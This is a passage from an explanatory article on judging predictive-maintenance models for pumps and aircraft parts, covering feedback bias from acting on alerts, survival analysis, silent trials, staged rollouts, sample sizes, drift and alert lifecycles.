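A useless model can look just as effective. Suppose it picks 17 pumps a year at random, and the team replaces the bearing in each. A random pump has less than a 1% chance of failing in the next 63 days, so nearly all of these pumps would have kept running anyway. A supplier could still report 17 avoided failures a year, worth 884,000, even though the alerts prevent only about one imminent failure every seven years.

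A prediction can cause the failure it predicts. If staff stop greasing a bearing because the model predicts it will fail in three weeks, it may well do so, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines this problem in medicine and argues that deploying a model is an intervention, so people should judge it by its effect on outcomes.

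### How successful alerts spoil the training data

The missing failures also affect the next model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. After a successful campaign, flu looks less dangerous, and a model trained on that year's data could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

Suppose 40% of pumps with a certain vibration pattern would fail if left alone. The team repairs a share of them equal to two or three times the predicted risk, up to 100%, and every repair works. Each new model learns only from the latest results, so:

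New prediction = 40% × (1 − share repaired)

| Model | Team repairs twice the predicted risk | Team repairs three times the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 8% | 0% |
| Third | 34% | 40% |
| Fourth | 13% | 0% |
| Eventually | 22% | Alternates between 40% and 0% |

The 22% is correct only while the team keeps repairing 44% of these pumps. Liley and colleagues show that either pattern can occur even when every model fits its own data perfectly. They also show that a better training method can appear worse than the one it replaces, which could lead a company to reject it.

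The plant should therefore record what the team did after each alert and keep the data from before the launch. It also has to keep the records of bearings removed before failure, without counting them as failures. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets consist largely of such incomplete records, and that discarding them or counting them as failures biases the estimates.

Suppose four bearings failed after an average of 800 days, and the team removed six others that were still working after 500 days each. Counting all ten as failures gives an average life of 620 days, and leaving out the six gives 800. Survival analysis instead counts the six as having lasted *at least* 500 days. Its simplest version, which assumes a constant failure rate, divides the total 6,200 days of service by the four failures to estimate an average life of 1,550 days.

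Even that figure is too high if alerts prompted the removals, because the team then took out the bearings most likely to fail. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) corrects for this by ending each record when someone intervenes and giving more weight to similar cases where nobody did. If the team repaired three of four similar pumps, the fourth would count as four. The method needs a record of whatever influenced the team's choice, and it can't work if the team repairs every pump with an alert.

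*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses a neural network to estimate how each machine would have performed with more or less maintenance. These estimates can help a planner, but they are not observed outcomes.

### Run the model silently before launch

A plant can see most directly what follows an alert by running the model on live data for a while without showing the alerts to the maintenance team. Unlike a test on old records, this trial also exposes late readings and broken data links. Normal maintenance continues, so technicians will still repair some faults before they cause a failure, and the plant should count those faults too.

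If a false alarm costs 1,000, the two-flag rule gains 250,000 a year, so hiding its alerts for three months gives up about 62,500. Only two or three failures would occur in that time, too few to measure recall. But staff could easily tell the one-flag rule, with about 26 false alarms, from the two-flag rule, with two or three. They would then need to follow the last flagged pumps for the usual 63 days before counting those alerts as false.

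Someone outside the maintenance team should read the hidden alerts and step in if one points to danger.

### Examine the parts that come off

After launch, the best evidence about a single alert is usually the old part. Pits in a bearing show that the fault was real, though not when the pump would have failed. Marking each alert "true" or "false" hides that difference, so the plant could grade what it finds:

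| Grade | Finding |
|---|---|
| 0 | Another proven cause, such as a loose sensor |
| 1 | No damage, using a method that should detect it |
| 2 | Early damage that might have taken months to cause a failure |
| 3 | Advanced damage, with failure likely within weeks |
| 4 | The pump had already stopped doing its job |

The plant can count grades 2 to 4 when judging whether the model detects damage, but it should give full credit only to grade 3 when estimating how much money the repairs saved. It should also examine some bearings removed for other reasons, without telling the examiner which ones had alerts. If many bearings with no alert are also grade 2, early damage is weak evidence that an alert was right.

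Inspections can miss real faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Airplane Components Failure Prognostics Full Cycle Automation*, a 2025 Boeing study by Wang, Wang and Osipychev, describes a fault in a cabin-air cooling machine whose symptom can fade without repair. The machine's blades rub against the case until they grind away the part that touches. In the study's model of airline records, the longer an airline waits to inspect, the less likely it is to find the fault. An inspection that finds nothing three weeks after an alert is therefore weaker evidence of a false alarm than one that finds nothing the next day.

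In its guidance *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, tells operators to report every component they remove because of a failure linked to vibration alerts, along with the vibration data. The company responsible for the monitoring system's design should then find the cause, check it against the system's assumptions and report back.

The guidance also distinguishes a "false alert", which was investigated and found to need no action, from a "false alarm", which led to unnecessary maintenance. A plant that records the two separately can see whether its reviewers are catching false alerts before they lead to unnecessary work.

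### Compare sites, or introduce the alerts in stages

Examining parts can't show whether the whole programme reduces failures. For that, the plant needs a comparison with machines that don't have the alerts.

Comparing two similar sites is the easiest option but the weakest. Reliabilityweb's *maintenance management* notes that one site may remove a part when it is failing while another waits until it has failed, so their records can differ even if the machines are identical. Comparing the *change* at each site removes differences that stay constant. Suppose failures fall from ten to six at a site with alerts and from ten to nine at a site without them. The alerts seem to have prevented three failures, but with so few failures, the 95% interval runs from about 15 fewer to nine more.

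Introducing the alerts in stages gives stronger evidence. The company draws lots to decide which sites or groups of pumps get alerts first, and the others serve as the comparison until they get them too. Every pump eventually gets the alerts, and the draw prevents managers from starting with the best-run site.

The strongest design randomly assigns machines to run with or without alerts and keeps the two groups separate for the whole trial. If the alerts halved the failure rate, a trial would need about 68 failures across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With alerts on half the 200 pumps, the plant would have about 7.5 failures a year, so the trial would take about nine years, or about one year across ten similar plants.

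### When leaving an alert unanswered is unacceptable

Silent running and random assignment both leave some correct alerts unanswered. For an ordinary bearing failure, the plant risks 52,000 each time. If the failure could injure someone or start a fire, as on the solvent pumps, it isn't acceptable to let a pump run just to see whether the model was right. Liley and colleagues raise the same ethical concern about patients whose doctors don't receive a risk score.

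Reliability engineers recognised this problem long before machine learning became common. Reliabilityweb quotes Resnikoff, who argued in 1978 that maintenance planners think they most need information about critical failures, but that collecting it is unacceptable because those failures could kill people.

Some alerts ground the helicopter, so operators cannot ignore them as an experiment. The alternative is to collect evidence while still responding to alerts. The CAA guidance, like the American circular on monitoring credit, relies on tests on damaged parts and a controlled introduction into service. During the introduction, the designer and operators check alerts against failures in service, track false alarms and adjust the thresholds. They also check practical matters, such as how often data downloads succeed.

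Under the guidance, a system should detect at least about 70% of the types of failure it is designed to find, a figure from a review in the mid-1990s. The guidance also suggests a limit of one alert leading to maintenance per 50 flying hours, or 20 a year for a helicopter that flies 1,000 hours. But it warns against avoiding false alerts by raising thresholds so far that the system misses developing failures.

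### How little ten failures prove

By Wilson's method, a common choice for small samples, six usable warnings in ten failures give a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 83%. The 26% to 88% given earlier comes from a more cautious method. More failures narrow the interval slowly:

| Usable warnings | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

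Telling two models apart takes even more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between usable recalls p₁ and p₂, an approximate formula is:

Failures needed per model = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a model that catches 60% of failures from one that catches 70%, the plant needs to test each on about 350 failures, or 35 years of the pump fleet's records. If the models catch 60% and 90%, about 29 failures each are enough. Testing both models on the same failures helps, because only the failures that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. If one model alone catches 15% of failures and the other alone catches 5%, the plant still needs about 155 failures. It would do better to pool records with other plants, or to choose between similar models by their false alarms, which are much more common than failures.

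Even a false-alarm rate is reliable only if the test is large enough. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports one false alarm in 20 tests as a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. For the pump fleet's 10,310 healthy scores a year, that would mean between about 13 and 2,600 false alarms. According to the paper, the rate also depends on the set-up and would rise if the system ran for longer on healthy machines.

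### Measures to keep

Five measures cover most of what the plant needs to know:

| Measure | How to record it | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time received | Days from the alert to the failure, or "at least" the days until someone stopped the pump | The threshold is too high or the data arrive late |
| Share of alerts acted on | Alerts that led to a measurement, inspection or repair, divided by all alerts | People have lost trust or have too little time |
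| Time from alert to decision | The median and the slowest tenth | Reviews are using up the 18 days |
| Findings per inspection | Inspections that found damage of grade 2 or worse, divided by all inspections | More alerts are false, or inspections come too late |
| Failures with no alert | Every such failure, with its readings from the previous 63 days | The model can't detect that fault, or a sensor was dead |

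The pump that gave an alert on 1 March and was stopped for repair on 15 March had a lead time of at least 14 days. Leaving out such cases would make the average lead time too short, because the longest warnings are the most likely to end in a repair.

The measures need to be read together, because a team can raise its findings per inspection by ignoring all but the most obvious alerts, which lowers its share of alerts acted on. Across the 17 airlines in Wang and colleagues' Boeing study, an average of 73% of alerts led to an inspection.

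### When the model drifts

A model's performance can change even if nobody touches its software. Engineers call this drift, and it has several common causes:

- **Sensors.** A technician refits a vibration sensor in a slightly different place, and the readings shift.
- **Operation.** Production runs the pumps faster, so healthy vibration no longer matches the training data.
- **Repairs.** A new type of bearing produces different vibration frequencies, or a realigned motor changes the normal level.

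The number of alerts can be an early sign of a problem. The two-flag rule produces about 1.4 a month, so five in one month would happen by chance only about once in five and a half years. If that happens, the analyst should look for a shared cause, such as a software update. A month with no alerts means little, because one month in four would have none by chance. A lack of first flags is more informative, because the fleet has about two a week and there is only about a 1% chance of a fortnight without any.

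Successful repairs can look like drift. As the team prevents the failures the model can detect, most of the remaining failures will be ones it can't, so recall calculated from the failure log will fall. Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a real change in the machines from the effect of acting on predictions. Inspecting removed parts helps, because it shows whether the model still detects damage.

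One response is to retrain the model often. ByteDance's system, described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trains on 80 days of data and validates on the next 20, and a new model goes live only if its precision is high enough. But 100 days after launch, all that data comes from a period when alerts were already affecting outcomes. The pump plant also couldn't copy this schedule, because it has fewer than three failures in 100 days. Instead, it could set a new baseline after a known change and run the revised model silently beside the old one before switching.

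### The life of an aircraft alert

Boeing manages thousands of alerts, and in 2025 three of its staff, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, proposed a way to keep track of them. Their paper, *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, divides an alert's life into initialization, service life and obsolescence, and divides service life into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What to check |
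|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Engineers study the fault, build the alert and test it on live data | Whether it meets a minimum performance based on costs |
| Burn-in | Airlines get used to the alert | Whether there are more or fewer alerts than expected |
| Optimization | Airlines act on it more often and send feedback | Use, lead time and computing load |
| Steady state | Alert numbers and use settle | How well it prevents the target failure |
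| Stagnation | Alert numbers or use fall sharply | Whether the alert is still needed |
| Obsolescence | A review board retires the alert and records why | Whether the lessons reach future designers |

Measuring an alert too early can make it look worse than it is, because airlines need time before they start using it. The length of the burn-in, the wait before measuring, should depend on how often the failure and the alert occur. It would have to be long for the pumps, which have ten failures a year.

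Precision and recall take a lot of work to calculate for thousands of alerts. Sindewald and colleagues therefore suggest first looking at how often airlines accept an alert and complete the work, then investigating the alerts that people most often reject or leave to expire. This is an easy way to find alerts that nobody uses, but it can't detect a bad alert that people trust. The random model at the start of this section would have a perfect acceptance rate, because the team acted on every alert.

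The paper describes one alert for a valve that controls cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. The valve failed mainly because of a torn seal. The first version used full flight recordings, which took one or two days to transmit and process. Other alerts based on large files can be delayed by hours or days. Boeing then built a version that runs on the aircraft and gives the alert in real time. Engineers can develop an alert on the detailed recordings and move it on board once they know which readings matter.

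Later the supplier modified the valve so that the seal rarely failed, which made the alert obsolete on modified aircraft. Boeing is turning the alert off for airlines that report making the change, which has already taken years. Airlines now want an alert for the new valve, but its faults are less clear, and the supplier is adding another measurement to help find them.

Sindewald and colleagues recommend setting limits for drift early and reviewing an alert when the component or its monitoring system changes. An alert that needs only small corrections doesn't have to be retired. It becomes a candidate for retirement if it still misses its minimum performance after the burn-in, if a redesign removes the fault, or if new onboard software makes it unnecessary. Keeping obsolete alerts tires operators and makes them trust the others less. The paper proposes this method based on experience and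 doesn't yet include figures showing that it improves results.

### What evaluations of working systems have measured

In ByteDance's trial, diagnostics, stress tests and hardware checks confirmed 40 of 50 alerts. With so few alerts, the true precision could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many interruptions the alerts prevented.

Wang and colleagues report weaker figures for the rule Boeing currently uses for the cabin-air machine, with 35% precision and 25% recall. They trained two replacements on records of 257 machine lifetimes. One had higher recall, at 61%, but only 18% precision. The airlines never received the new alerts, so the researchers simulated the airlines' responses from their past inspections and delays. The old alerts may also have prompted some of the removals in those records. If so, the new models' scores could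 partly reflect how well they predict the effects of the old rule.

*IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) claims a much larger benefit, with over 42% fewer failures than under calendar-based inspections. A percentage like this means little without the number of failures and a fair comparison. A plant that averages ten failures a year will have six or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. If it buys a system after a year with 15 failures, a return to the average will look like a 33% improvement.

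Some of the clearest field comparisons come from water pumps in rural Africa, where sensors reported failures that had already happened. *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery* (Nagel, Beach and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of maintenance for 181 pumps in Rwanda over seven months. Under normal maintenance, the median repair took about 152 days and 68% of pumps were working on average. Where technicians made regular rounds, the median was 57 days. Where staff used the sensor data to send out a dedicated repair team, about 91% of pumps were working.

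The sensors and the repair team arrived at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. UNC (2018) concludes from this work that sensor data help only when a repair service responds quickly. The same uncertainty applies to a project in Kenya. SDSN TReNDS's *Handpump data improves water access* (2018) reports that average repair time there fell from 27 days to three after the project introduced sensors and a new maintenance service together.

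A newer estimate, from a model rather than a trial, is that scheduled maintenance to prevent handpump failures could cut downtime by as much as 60% in some settings. It appeared in a March 2026 article carried by allAfrica, written by researchers who used 47,000 records of pump condition to plan maintenance visits.
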